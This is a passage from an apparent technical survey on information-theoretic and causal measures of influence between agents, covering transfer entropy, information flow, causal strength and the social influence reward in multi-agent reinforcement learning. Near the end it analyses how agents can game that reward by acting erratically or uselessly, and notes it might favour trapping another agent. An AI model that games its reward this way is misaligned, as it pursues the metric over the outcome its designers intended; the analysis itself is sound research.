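The shared flows are easier to interpret. Shared flow was significant from 134 stocks to the index, and from the index to 2 stocks. The index tended to reverse its own daily moves, and the stocks moved with it on the same day, so a stock's past predicted the index through information already in the index's own past. Lagged mutual information alone would have made those stocks look influential.

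### Plans, conventions and copies

Agents can coordinate very well without influencing each other while they do so. If everyone in a country drives on the left, no driver is responding to another's choice of side. The choice never varies, so its entropy is zero, and so is every measure of influence based on that choice.

When coordinated behaviour varies, transfer entropy can be positive even though neither agent influences the other. Suppose two guards memorise the same random patrol schedule and one starts a round later than the other. Transfer entropy from the early guard to the late one is 1 bit per binary choice, because both follow a schedule that was randomly chosen in advance. The same is true of two copies of a program with the same random seed if one starts a round late. If the copies start together, transfer entropy is zero and the 1 bit per round appears as instantaneous exchange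 instead.

Riedl and Rosas observe that cloned or synchronised parts can provide only redundant information. This is true of copies that run in step, but a copy that runs one round ahead gives unique information about the other's next action and so looks like a leader.

Shared training has a similar but looser effect, so Batra and colleagues needed a control without messages in their study of debating language models.

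### Messages that the receiver ignores

Influence can be hard to recognise even when agents exchange messages. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. Most metrics then in use measured only signalling.

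The researchers trained pairs of agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its policy to obtain more reward. The agents, whose interests partly conflicted, played one-round games in which each had two, four or eight possible actions. A table of payoffs gave each agent's reward for every combination of actions, and the researchers drew new payoffs at random for every game. Both agents saw all the payoffs, each sent the other a message with no reward deducted for sending it, and then both acted at the same time.

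The agents appeared to learn to announce their intentions. Speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, was far above its value for random messages. The researchers then repeated the training with every message replaced by a random one before it reached the receiver. Nothing an agent said could affect anyone, but speaker consistency barely changed. These are their averages, converted to bits:

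| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Messages scrambled before arrival | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The correlation arose because each agent used the same neural network layers to produce both its action and its message. For the agent to choose well, those layers had to group games by the action they called for, so the messages reflected that grouping even when the message output was untrained. When separate networks produced the actions and messages, the correlation almost vanished.

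The receivers in the normally trained pairs almost entirely ignored the messages. Lowe and colleagues changed the message and measured how far the receiver's action probabilities shifted. In 89.3% of games with two actions, and in 99.9% of games with eight, this measure was within 2% of its value for a receiver that ignores messages. Rewards were about the same when the messages were scrambled. An agent could predict its opponent's action about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the message together, so it had little to gain from listening.

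The payoffs are also a common cause of one agent's message and the other's action, so an analyst who left them out could mistake a correlation between the two for listening. Leaving them out can also hide real listening. Lowe and colleagues imagine a sender that always announces its action truthfully and a receiver that always makes the best reply. With random payoffs, the two actions are equally often the best reply to a given message, so the mutual information between message and reply, averaged over games, is zero. This is the same structure as the game with A, C and B, with the payoffs in place of C's coin.

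Lowe and colleagues suspect this failure could occur wherever messages and actions share layers, but they don't claim that it is common. They also warn against testing for influence by switching the messages off after training. A network can then fail because its input is unfamiliar, even if the messages contained nothing useful.

### Language models that share only feedback

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied coordination without messages between agents. Groups of ten agents, all running GPT-4.1, tried to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. Each agent chose a number from 0 to 50, saw only its own guesses, and learned after each round whether the group's total was too high or too low. If all the agents adjust the same way, the total tends to overshoot and then undershoot repeatedly, so a group does better if its members respond differently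 from one another.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents in the plain condition received only the game's instructions. Agents in the second condition also received a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. Agents in the third received a persona and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and complement it.

One of his tests asks whether the group's total error predicts its own next value better than the individual guesses do separately:

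I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′)

V is the group's current error, V′ is its next error, and Xₖ is agent k's guess minus an equal share of the target. A positive value indicates synergy, but redundancy among the agents can make the value negative even when synergy is present. After bias correction, the typical value was above zero in every condition. The evidence for synergy comes from the pooled results, because only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the 5% significance threshold, fewer than expected by chance.

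Independent agents that follow the same feedback might produce a similar pattern. To check, Riedl simulated agents that run a fixed binary search, repeatedly guessing the middle of the remaining range and ignoring the other agents. He used their behaviour as a baseline for another test, which measures synergy between pairs. With guesses sorted into three levels, only the groups told to think about others exceeded this baseline (p = 0.025, against 0.999 for plain groups and 0.896 for groups given only personas).

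This is weak evidence. When Riedl instead removed a simple time trend from the same three-level data, the pattern reversed, and the groups told to think about others were the only ones to fail (p = 0.991). He attributes this to sparse data. When he pooled all the conditions, the first test was still positive against the binary-search baseline. Overall success rates didn't differ significantly between conditions, and repeats with four other models gave positive results on only some tests.

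Even strong evidence of synergy would not show that one agent influenced another. Some of the agents told to think about others explained their guesses by what the other agents would probably do, and one chose the midpoint because it expected others to guess on either side. Copies of the same model can coordinate this way without any contact, because they have similar expectations. Riedl doesn't claim to have shown the direction of causation.

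In this game, one agent's guess can influence the other nine by tipping the total from too low to too high, which changes the feedback they respond to. Until a group succeeds, the feedback has only two values, so it can carry at most 1 bit per round from all ten agents combined. Conditioning on the feedback cannot separate influence from coordination, because it is both the common cause of everyone's next guess and the only path from one agent to another. Given the feedback and B's own guesses, A's guesses add nothing to a forecast of B, whether A tipped the total in every round or in none. To find out whether A influenced B, a researcher would have to change A's guess and run the round again.

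## Measures based on intervening on an agent's actions

Changing one agent's action and observing the other can also reveal influence that transfer entropy misses. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives the example of two agents that copy each other perfectly. In round 1, either A goes and B stops, or A stops and B goes, with equal probability. Each agent then repeats the other's last action, so both alternate between going and stopping, with one going whenever the other stops.

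A's last action completely determines B's next one, and vice versa. Yet the transfer entropy is zero in both directions, as it was for agents that alternate out of habit, because each agent's own last action already predicts its next one perfectly.

Now suppose that A and B ignore each other, and each reverses its own last action. If they start out of step, the records look the same as before, so any measure that depends only on the records has the same value in both games. An experimenter can tell the games apart by forcing A to go when it was about to stop. If B copies A, B goes in the next round. If B reverses its own last action, it stops, as it would have done anyway.

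### Information flow

Ay and Polani compare their approach to tracing water by pouring dye into a river. The dye has to be something the river doesn't normally contain, so that any trace of it downstream must have come from the experimenter. Setting A's action from outside has the same purpose, because a common cause can no longer explain a match between A's action and B's. They define the information flow from A to B as

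Flow(A → B) = Σ p(a) p(b | do(a)) log₂ [p(b | do(a)) / Σ p(a′) p(b | do(a′))]

To calculate information flow, we find B's probabilities after forcing each of A's possible actions, then average them using the frequencies with which A normally takes those actions. Information flow is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between B's behaviour after a forced action and this average. In the copying game, forcing A to "go" makes B go and forcing A to "stop" makes B stop, so the flow is 1 bit. If the agents only reverse their own actions, forcing A's action doesn't affect B's behaviour, so the flow is zero.

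The experimenter can also hold other variables, S, at chosen values, which Ay and Polani call imposing them:

Flow(A → B | do(S)) = Σ p(s) p(a | do(s)) p(b | do(a), do(s)) log₂ [p(b | do(a), do(s)) / Σ p(a′ | do(s)) p(b | do(a′), do(s))]

An experimenter can separate A's direct influence on B from its influence through an intermediary by controlling what the intermediary does. Suppose A tosses two fair coins, tells B one result directly, and sends the other through a messenger, and B's action records both. The information flow from A to B is 2 bits if the experimenter doesn't control the messenger, and 1 bit if she dictates what the messenger says.

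Imposing a variable can also increase the flow. In the stay-or-switch game, where A signals whether B should repeat or reverse its last action, forcing A to signal "switch" leaves B equally likely to go or stop, so the flow is zero. If the experimenter also sets B's last action, A's signal determines B's next action and the flow is 1 bit. Ay and Polani point out that flows of information, unlike flows of matter, are not additive.

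Even in the copying game, the result depends on which actions the experimenter imposes. Ay and Polani's formula for the game imposes B's whole history. But A's last action copies one of B's earlier actions, so imposing all of B's past actions also fixes that action, and the formula gives zero from the second step on. The 1 bit they report is correct if the experimenter imposes nothing, or only B's latest action.

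But unlike transfer entropy, information flow can be positive only if the causal diagram contains a chain of arrows from A to B that avoids the imposed variables, as Ay and Polani prove. A hidden coin that drives both agents therefore can't produce information flow. Such a chain doesn't guarantee positive flow, since the stay-or-switch game has an arrow from A to B and the flow can still be zero.

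### Cutting the arrow

Janzing and colleagues intervene on the connection between the agents and leave the agents themselves alone. They picture each arrow in a causal diagram as a wire. To measure the arrow from A to B, they cut the wire and feed B's end with a random signal, which has the same overall probabilities as A's action but is independent of it and of everything else. If C stands for B's other direct causes, B's behaviour after the cut is

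p_cut(b | c) = Σ p(a′) p(b | a′, c)

Causal strength is the divergence between B's real behaviour and its behaviour after the cut:

Strength(A → B) = Σ p(a, b, c) log₂ [p(b | a, c) / p_cut(b | c)]

Causal strength measures the effect of cutting an arrow in a causal diagram. Suppose a vaccine often fails in elderly people, who are also the keenest to have it. Cutting the arrow from a patient's decision to infection means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who asked for one. Causal strength compares, at each age, the infection rates that people's own decisions produce with the rates under this random distribution. If an analyst already knows the rule by which agent B acts, including any random element, she can imitate the cut on recorded data by shuffling agent A's actions among the rounds and calculating what B would have done.

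Causal strength is related to conditional mutual information by

Strength(A → B) = I(A; B | C) + D(p(b | c) ‖ p_cut(b | c))

The divergence D accounts for the influence that conditioning on C leaves out when A's action is nearly a copy of C. D is zero when A and C are independent.

### Five postulates

To justify their definition, Janzing and colleagues propose five properties that a measure of causal strength should have, and argue that earlier measures each lack at least one.

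| Postulate | Requirement | Measures that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Markov condition | If some arrows have zero strength, the diagram without them must still fit the observed probabilities | Information flow, imposing nothing |
| Mutual information | If the diagram is just A → B, the strength is I(A; B) | Transfer entropy and directed information, when combined with locality |
| Locality | The strength depends only on how B responds to its direct causes and on the joint probabilities of those causes | Information flow, imposing B's other causes |
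| Quantitative causal Markov condition | The strength is at least the conditional mutual information of A and B, given B's other direct causes | Information flow, imposing nothing |
| Heredity | If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every part of it | An earlier cutting measure by Ay and Krakauer |

The copying game is an argument against transfer entropy and directed information as measures of influence. B's only direct cause in the game is A's last action. Locality means that the strength of A's influence doesn't depend on where A got that action, and the mutual information postulate then requires a strength of 1 bit. Both measures give zero because they condition on B's past.

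The information flow from A to B can be zero even when A's signal affects B. Suppose B goes when the signals of A and C differ and stops when they match. C's signal is a fair coin toss, and A's is a very unreliable copy of it. Whichever signal an experimenter forces A to send, B is equally likely to go or stop, so the flow is zero if the experimenter doesn't also set C's signal. But anyone who knows C's signal can learn almost 1 bit about B from A's, and a causal diagram without an arrow from A to B couldn't account for that.

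Imposing C's signal solves this problem but creates another. Suppose the two signals always match. If A copies C, imposing C's signal also sets A's, and the flow is zero. If C copies A, A's signal can still vary, and the flow is 1 bit. The signals' joint probabilities and B's rule are the same in both cases, so the difference violates locality.

Ay and Krakauer's measure also cuts arrows, but when it cuts several at once, it keeps the replacement signals correlated. If A and C always match, their replacements match too, and B stops in every round, just as it did before the cut. The two arrows together then have zero strength, although each arrow alone has a strength of 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues avoid this by making the replacement signals independent.

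These arguments depend heavily on locality, which one could reasonably reject. Under locality, it makes no difference whether A decided something for itself or passed on what B had just done, but for some purposes we want to know which happened. Janzing and colleagues don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy their postulates.

### The measures side by side

Here are the values from A to B, in bits per round, for four games:

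| Game | Transfer entropy | Flow, imposing nothing | Flow, imposing B's last action | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden coin drives both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B stays or switches as A signals | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B copy each other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each reverses its own last action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Janzing and colleagues concede that perfect copying is a "somewhat unfair" test of transfer entropy, since no amount of observation could distinguish agents that copy each other perfectly from agents that reverse their own actions. They therefore add errors to the copying. In the earlier game, where each agent follows the other nine times in ten, transfer entropy is 0.211 bits per round and causal strength is 0.531. If each agent miscopies one action in a hundred, causal strength rises to 0.919 bits while transfer entropy drops to 0.060. Transfer entropy therefore shrinks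 as B follows A more faithfully, even though records of copying with errors contain enough information to show who copies whom.

We can't add causal strengths together, as the stay-or-switch game shows. Cutting the arrow from A's signal turns B's next action into a coin toss, so that arrow has a strength of 1 bit. Cutting the arrow from B's own last action has the same effect, so its strength is also 1 bit. Cutting both arrows also produces a coin toss, so their joint strength is 1 bit, not 2. A's strength of 1 bit therefore doesn't mean that A accounts for all of B's behaviour, or for half of it.

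The strength of several arrows together can also be larger than the sum of their individual strengths. Suppose three advisers repeat the same fair coin toss and B follows the majority. Cutting one adviser's arrow doesn't change what B does, because the other two outvote the random replacement. Each arrow therefore has zero strength, while all three together have a strength of 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues use an example like this to argue that finding joint influence may require cutting many arrows at once.

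*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) offers a measure whose parts add up to the total uncertainty about the outcome. It treats the outcome as a function of independent random inputs and measures how much learning each input reduces that uncertainty. The reduction depends on which inputs the observer already knows, so the measure averages over every order in which she could learn them, a method borrowed from game theory. If A's signal and B's last action in the stay-or-switch game are independent coin tosses, A's signal contributes nothing when the observer learns it first and 1 bit when she learns it second, or 0.5 bits on average. B's last action contributes the other 0.5 bits.

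The drawback is that the measure can differ between two cases that an experimenter can't tell apart by forcing A's signal, unless they also see B's private coin. In the first case, as before, B follows the signal when the coin lands heads and does the opposite on tails. In the second, B ignores A and lets the coin decide. B goes half the time in both cases, whatever A does, but the measure gives A half a bit in the first and zero in the second. Janzing and colleagues defend the half bit by comparing B's action to an encrypted message, to which the original text has contributed even if we don't have the key.

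### Information transfer and causal effect

The copying game doesn't have to be a problem for transfer entropy if the measure isn't meant to capture causal effect. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) takes this view. It distinguishes information transfer, which is how much knowing A's action helps us predict B's, from causal effect, which is how much changing A's action would alter B's. Transfer entropy measures information transfer, and information flow measures causal effect.

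One study compared information flow with transfer entropy on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, each cell updates its state based on its own last state and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule the study used, most of the row forms a repeating background, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. Information flow from each cell to the next one on its right averaged 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy, with 16 steps of the target's history, averaged 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits after also conditioning on the target's other neighbour.

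Much of the gap came from the background, where each cell repeats a cycle of up to four steps, so its own past predicts its next state and transfer entropy is close to zero. But a cell couldn't sustain the longest cycles alone, and changing a neighbour's state would change its own, so information flow was about as high as in the gliders. The background is like the copying game with many more players. Transfer entropy was high at the gliders, where a cell's own past didn't predict what arrived.

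A researcher who wants to know whether A influences B is asking about causal effect, which is different from information transfer. Lizier and Prokopenko found positive transfer entropy even between cells two places apart in a cellular automaton, although no influence can travel that far in one step. They conclude that an analyst should first use information flow, where possible, to find B's causes, and then apply transfer entropy only to those. *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (2022) likewise treats information transfer and causal relation as related but not equivalent.

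Once we know that A influences B, transfer entropy can measure how much information A adds about B beyond what B's past contains. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (Schamberg and Coleman, 2018) breaks this measure down by what happened in each round. When the agents miscopy one action in ten, A's action shifts the forecast of B by 0.04 bits if A copied B correctly and by 1.79 bits if A made a mistake. The average over rounds is the transfer entropy, which in this game is 0.211 bits, most of it from rounds where A made a mistake.

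Schamberg and Coleman think the "correct" measure depends on the problem. Causal strength and information flow are better suited to the copying game if the problem is control, because anyone who took over A's actions could steer B in every round. But if the problem is finding where a pattern started, it matters that A was mostly repeating B. Janzing and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2021 paper, using the example of a late train that delays a second train, which then delays a third. The second train affects the third, but it may have added no delay of its own.

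### What these measures require

Causal strength is reliable only if the causal diagram is correct. If an analyst doesn't know about the hidden coin and draws an arrow from A to B, the formula gives a strength of 1 bit, the same false result as transfer entropy. The formula cuts the arrow only in the diagram, so it can't test whether A actually influences B. Physically forcing A's signal would reveal the mistake, even to an experimenter who didn't know about the coin. To isolate A's direct influence, however, she would still need the diagram to decide what to impose.

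When nobody can force A's action, recorded data can sometimes take the place of an experiment. The back-door adjustment uses a set of recorded variables, U, that A doesn't affect and that block every path between A and B that starts with an arrow into A:

p(b | do(a)) = Σ p(u) p(b | a, u)

If the records include the coin flips, an analyst would compare B's actions after "go" and after "stop" separately for heads and tails, then average the two comparisons using the frequencies of heads and tails. This works only if each signal occurs with both heads and tails. If A always copies the coin, there are no rounds with heads and "stop", and the records can't show what B would have done in one. Lizier and Prokopenko had this problem when they allowed for influence from two cells away. Some combinations of states never occurred, so they had to use their knowledge of the automaton's rule.

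When intervention and adjustment are both impossible, they suggest substituting transfer entropy, conditioned on all of B's other causes and on only those of B's past actions that directly affect its next one. In the automaton this gave 0.521 bits, against 0.523 for information flow. The two values are very close, but they come from one system, and the analyst must already know much of what the method is meant to find out. In the copying game, none of B's past actions directly affects its next one, so she should leave them all out, which gives the correct 1 bit. If B instead reverses its own last action, she should include that action, which gives the correct zero. Both games produce identical records, so she has to know which one B is playing before she can choose.

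Combinations of actions that never occur can affect the measure even when an experiment is possible. In another example from Ay and Polani, restated in terms of agents, A and C both copy a lamp and B copies A. The flow from A to B, imposing C's signal, is 1 bit. If B instead copies A only when A and C agree, and tosses a coin when they disagree, the flow drops to 0.31 bits. The records stay the same, because A and C never disagree without intervention. The experiment correctly measures how B would react to a disagreement, but this may be of little interest to someone studying what normally happens.

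Finally, the researcher has to choose how often A takes each action. Information flow and causal strength both normally use A's actual frequencies. For the B that obeys A's signal nine times in ten, both measures therefore equal the mutual information, and all three fall to zero if A always signals "go". An experimenter who picks the signals by tossing a fair coin would still find 0.531 bits, because her result depends only on how B responds to each signal.

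## The counterfactual social influence reward

When agent B is a program, a researcher can find out how B would have responded to a different action by A without running the game again. B's policy is a neural network that takes in what B observes, including A's action, and outputs a probability for each action B could take. The researcher changes A's action in the input, runs the network again and reads the new probabilities. Jaques and colleagues used this method to give agents extra reward during training for actions that change what other agents do.

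### How to calculate the reward

Suppose A has taken action a, and let z be B's situation, meaning what B currently sees and remembers. B's actual policy is p(b | a, z). To calculate the reward, replace a with each action a′ that A could have taken, and find B's policy in each case. Then average these policies, weighting each one by the probability that A takes that action in this situation:

p(b | z) = Σ p(a′ | z) p(b | a′, z)

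This average is the best forecast of B for someone who knows B's situation but not what A did. The influence reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between B's actual policy and the average:

c = D(p(b | a, z) ‖ p(b | z))

If there are several other agents, A receives the sum of the divergences for all of them. A's full reward at each step is αe + βc, where e is what A earned in the game and the researcher chooses the weights α and β.

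In the earlier example where B obeys nine times in ten and A signals "go" in 90% of rounds, A would receive 0.04 bits for each "go" and 1.79 bits for each "stop". A's average reward would be 0.211 bits, which equals the mutual information between A's signals and B's actions.

The two are always equal. The expected reward in situation z is

Σ p(a | z) D(p(b | a, z) ‖ p(b | z)) = Σ p(a | z) p(b | a, z) log₂ [p(b | a, z) / p(b | z)]

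Since p(a | z) p(b | a, z) is the joint probability p(a, b | z), this becomes

Σ p(a, b | z) log₂ [p(a, b | z) / (p(a | z) p(b | z))] = I(A; B | Z = z)

Averaging over situations gives the conditional mutual information I(A; B | Z). Jaques and colleagues could have rewarded A with an estimate of this quantity, but they rewarded each action separately so that A could more easily learn which of its actions were influential. They caution that whether training increases the mutual information depends on how the learning goes.

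The average p(b | z) always contains B's actual policy with weight p(a | z), so the reward for an action can't exceed log₂ [1 / p(a | z)]. A therefore gets no reward for an action it was certain to take, even if any other action would have changed B's behaviour completely. Transfer entropy has the same weakness in the copying game. If A always copies B's last action, B's memory already determines what A will do, so A gets no reward however faithfully B copies A.

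### What makes the reward causal

The calculation gives a causal effect only under certain conditions. One is that A chooses before B. If each agent's choice depended on the other's choice in the same time step, the causal diagram would contain a loop. In the basic version, Jaques and colleagues therefore divide the agents into influencers, which act first and earn the influence reward, and the rest, which respond.

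B's observation and memory must also stay fixed while A's action changes. Otherwise, a shared history could make the two agents' actions correlate. In the game where a hidden coin drives both agents, B acts on a toss it saw one round earlier. The toss is in B's memory, so swapping A's signal leaves B's policy unchanged and the reward is zero, although transfer entropy is 1 bit. In the stay-or-switch game, B's memory of its last action stays fixed, so swapping "stay" for "switch" reverses B's next action, and A earns the full bit.

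Jaques and colleagues could meet these conditions because they had built all the networks and could store every input, so no common cause could go unrecorded. But the basic reward requires access to B's network during training. One of their later versions avoids this requirement by having each agent learn to predict the others.

The basic reward covers only B's choice in the same time step. If A does something now that leads B to change course a hundred steps later, A receives no influence reward for that later change, unless its action also affected B at once. The learning algorithm takes future rewards into account, so A can still learn to work towards a position from which its actions will immediately influence B.

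### Two games about apples

The experiments used two games in which five agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for every apple they collect. Each agent sees only part of the grid. An agent can also fire a beam, which takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 points from any agent it hits. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), which used the same two games, gives an episode length of 1,000 steps.

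In Cleanup, apples grow in a field away from a river. Waste builds up in the river and slows their growth, so an agent has to clean it. Cleaning earns no reward, and the other agents can eat the new apples while the cleaner is away.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and if the agents pick every apple in an area, none grow back there. Each agent is tempted to pick apples before the others do, but the group collects more over an episode if everyone holds back.

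In both games an agent can gain by exploiting the others, but every agent does better when all cooperate than when none do. Jaques and colleagues therefore treat the collective return, the total reward of all five agents, as a sign of how well the group has learned to cooperate.

### Three experiments

Each agent had its own neural network, trained with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a standard reinforcement learning method. The main baseline was a group of A3C agents with no influence reward.

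The first experiment tested the basic reward in groups with one to four influencers. Agents could see what the others did even when the others were out of view, which might help by itself, so a second baseline gave agents this information without the influence reward. These agents did somewhat better than plain A3C agents, but the groups with influencers eventually did better still.

In the second experiment, every agent also sent a symbol at each step, which the others received one step later. The influence reward trained only the choice of symbol, while the game's reward trained the agents' movements. Jaques and colleagues argue that an agent trained this way will respond only to messages that help it. The baseline agents had the same channel but learned to use it from the game's reward alone. In Cleanup, the best results came from setting α to zero for the messages, so that only the influence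 reward trained the choice of symbol.

In the third experiment, each agent learned a model of the other agents and used it to estimate its own influence, so no agent needed access to another's network. All five agents could earn the reward, but only for influencing agents they could see. The baseline agents learned the same model but received no reward based on it.

These are the final collective returns:

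| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C baseline | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Inequity aversion, an earlier method, penalises agents when their rewards differ from those of the rest of the group. Unlike the influence methods, it requires agents to see each other's rewards. Jaques and colleagues took the scores for inequity aversion from earlier work.

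All three influence methods beat the A3C baseline in both games, by anywhere from 21% to a factor of four, but none beats inequity aversion in both. The basic and message versions beat it only in Harvest, and the version with a model of other agents beats it only in Cleanup. Jaques and colleagues' claim that influence agents surpassed the previous best scores in these games is therefore true only if we pick a different version for each game.

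### How agents gained influence

Jaques and colleagues also watched recordings of the groups that scored well, because the returns don't show what the influencers did. One Cleanup group had a single influencer. The other agents wandered at random while waiting for apples to grow, but the influencer stood still and moved only to go after an apple.

The influencer's movements therefore carried information about apples. In one recorded moment, the influencer set off towards an apple that a second agent couldn't see. The second agent's action probabilities shifted, because a moving influencer meant there was an apple nearby. At another moment, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet because the influencer didn't approach the field. Jaques and colleagues saw similar signalling in Harvest and compared it to the dance that honeybees use to tell each other where food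 is.

The signalling also shows why the weights in the reward depend on B's situation. Suppose the influencer moves whenever it sees an apple and stays still otherwise. If B can't see the field, it doesn't know whether the influencer will move, so the average includes B's responses to both actions and the influencer earns a reward. If the weights came from the influencer's policy given what the influencer sees, its action would be certain and the reward would be zero.

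The recordings are a few selected examples, so they don't show how often such signalling occurred. In the message experiment, Jaques and colleagues found that influence came in short bursts, with an agent's influence above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. The mutual information between one agent's message and another's next action was high in these moments, but not over the whole run. This is partly true by construction, since the influence reward is itself a step-by-step estimate of this mutual information. Still, averaging over a whole episode can hide most of the influence in it.

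A simpler test used a room with two agents, one of them trapped in a box. The free agent could open the box or collect apples, which never ran out. An ordinary A3C agent opened the box in 0% of trajectories, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88%, usually within the first few steps. The influence reward spiked when the box opened.

The box test confirms that the reward encourages actions that have a large effect on another agent. The effect helped the other agent because of how the researchers had designed the room. If the box had been open at the start, the same reward might have favoured shutting the other agent in. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) states that the reward is for influence regardless of whether it benefits the agent or its targets.

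### Best settings and missing seeds

Jaques and colleagues searched at random over learning rates and other settings, ran each combination with five random seeds, and presented learning curves for the combination that scored highest. This tends to overstate the winner's performance, because some settings score well by luck. The influence methods also had more settings to tune than the baselines, including the weight of the influence reward and how quickly to phase it in.

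Jaques and colleagues gave the baselines an equally large search over the settings that all the methods share. They also plotted the results for the five best settings of each method, and the influence methods stayed ahead. This makes it less likely that one lucky setting explains the whole advantage, although results from the five best settings also benefit from selection. A stricter approach is to choose the settings on one group of seeds and report the results on another, as *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) does.

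The best settings for basic influence also differed between the games. In Cleanup, the best group had one influencer, used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and gave the influence reward to the agents being influenced. In Harvest, the best group had three influencers and used pointwise mutual information, which is log₂ [p(b | a, z) / p(b | z)] for the action that B actually takes. If B obeys nine times in ten and A signals "go" and "stop" equally often, A gains 0.85 bits when B obeys and loses 2.32 bits when it doesn't, which again averages 0.531. Jaques and colleagues report that the choice of measure made little difference, but the scores of 190 and 1,073 come from two rather different versions of the method, and neither used the divergence in the main formula.

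Jaques and colleagues excluded runs from the Harvest results if one agent failed to learn to collect apples, as earlier researchers had done. With one fewer agent eating them, the apples lasted longer and the collective return was very high, so including these runs would have counted an agent's failure as successful cooperation.

*Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a similar outcome in a version of Harvest where agents can temporarily remove each other from play. The apples last because some agents have been removed, not because any have learned restraint.

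Collective return can also be misleading in Cleanup. Jaques and colleagues trained another set of agents to value the whole group's reward. These agents achieved high collective returns, but in every solution that scored more than 20 points, at least one agent ended with a reward of zero or less. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* found the same problem in its own version of the game. Two kinds of learner that could see the others' true rewards had the highest collective returns, but their poorest agent stayed at zero for the whole run.

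To allow for this, Jaques and colleagues also multiplied each collective return by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all agents earn the same. The influence methods still had the highest final scores, which is better evidence of cooperation than the totals alone.

### Later comparisons

No one appears to have published an independent reproduction of the original three experiments using the same learning algorithm, A3C, and a similar search for good settings. Jaques helped write an open-source version of the two games, which made later comparisons easier. But the documentation in one copy of that code, timf34's *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, includes results only for PPO (proximal policy optimisation) with untuned settings, and lists A3C as untested.

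Other researchers have compared the influence reward with rival methods in these games, with much less favourable results. In the earliest comparison, a master's thesis titled *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) found no conclusive evidence that extra rewards of this kind changed the outcome in either game under PPO. PPO didn't succeed in Harvest with or without them. Heemskerk notes that both findings are for untuned settings.

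Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the influence reward as a rival to their own method. So did Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi (2023), in *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their average collective returns were:

| Game and algorithm | Runs | Baseline | Inequity aversion | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
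| Cleanup, PPO | 13 | 484.4 | 431.7 | 554.2 |
| Cleanup, PPO | 7 | 470.9 | 401.6 | 525.3 |
| Harvest, A3C | 5 | 622.2 | 494.7 | 475.5 |

In Cleanup, the influence reward improved on the baseline by 14% in the first paper and 12% in the second. In Harvest, it did 24% worse than the baseline. The Harvest figures are the same in both papers, so they count as one test, which used four agents instead of five. When Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi trained the Harvest agents with PPO, all the methods performed almost identically.

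These tests have their own weaknesses. The researchers were promoting other methods, and according to the first paper, the settings in Cleanup weren't tuned. Inequity aversion also fell below the baseline in both games, although it had clearly beaten A3C in earlier work, so poor settings may have held back both it and the influence reward.

With PPO, agents with no extra reward scored over 470 in Cleanup, compared with 89 for the original A3C baseline and 392 for the best influence method. If the papers count returns in the same way, changing the learning algorithm raised scores more than adding the influence reward did.

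Tuning doesn't seem to account for all of the difference. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) tuned every method they tested. Each game had five agents, all of which could earn the influence reward using a learned model of the others. In Cleanup, they did only slightly better than independent PPO agents, and about as well as agents with a curiosity reward, which an agent gets for reaching states it failed to predict. The curiosity reward isn't specific to other agents, so the small gain may have come just from exploring more. In Harvest, most methods performed about equally well.

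But Xiang and colleagues trained their agents for at most one million steps, because they wanted to compare methods that learn from little experience. In their first experiment, Jaques and colleagues took between 20 million and 350 million steps just to phase in the influence reward. The reward's advantage could therefore have appeared long after the point where Xiang and colleagues stopped training.

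## Earning an influence reward through erratic or useless behaviour

The influence reward that Jaques and colleagues designed is almost zero for an action that A was nearly certain to take. A can therefore earn more by becoming less predictable, whether or not anyone benefits.

### Why rare actions pay

Take the B that obeys nine times in ten, and let A signal "go" in 99% of rounds. B's average probability of going is then 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892. The rewards for the two signals are

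c(go) = 0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.892) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.108) = 0.0005 bits

c(stop) = 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.892) + 0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.108) = 2.44 bits

One "stop" earns A as much reward as about 5,000 "go" signals, but A sends "stop" so rarely that its average is only 0.025 bits per round. If A sent the two signals equally often, it would average 0.531 bits, about 21 times as much, even though B would respond to each signal exactly as before.

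Let q be the probability that A signals "go" and R(q) its average reward. The slope of R is the difference between the two rewards:

dR/dq = c(go) − c(stop)

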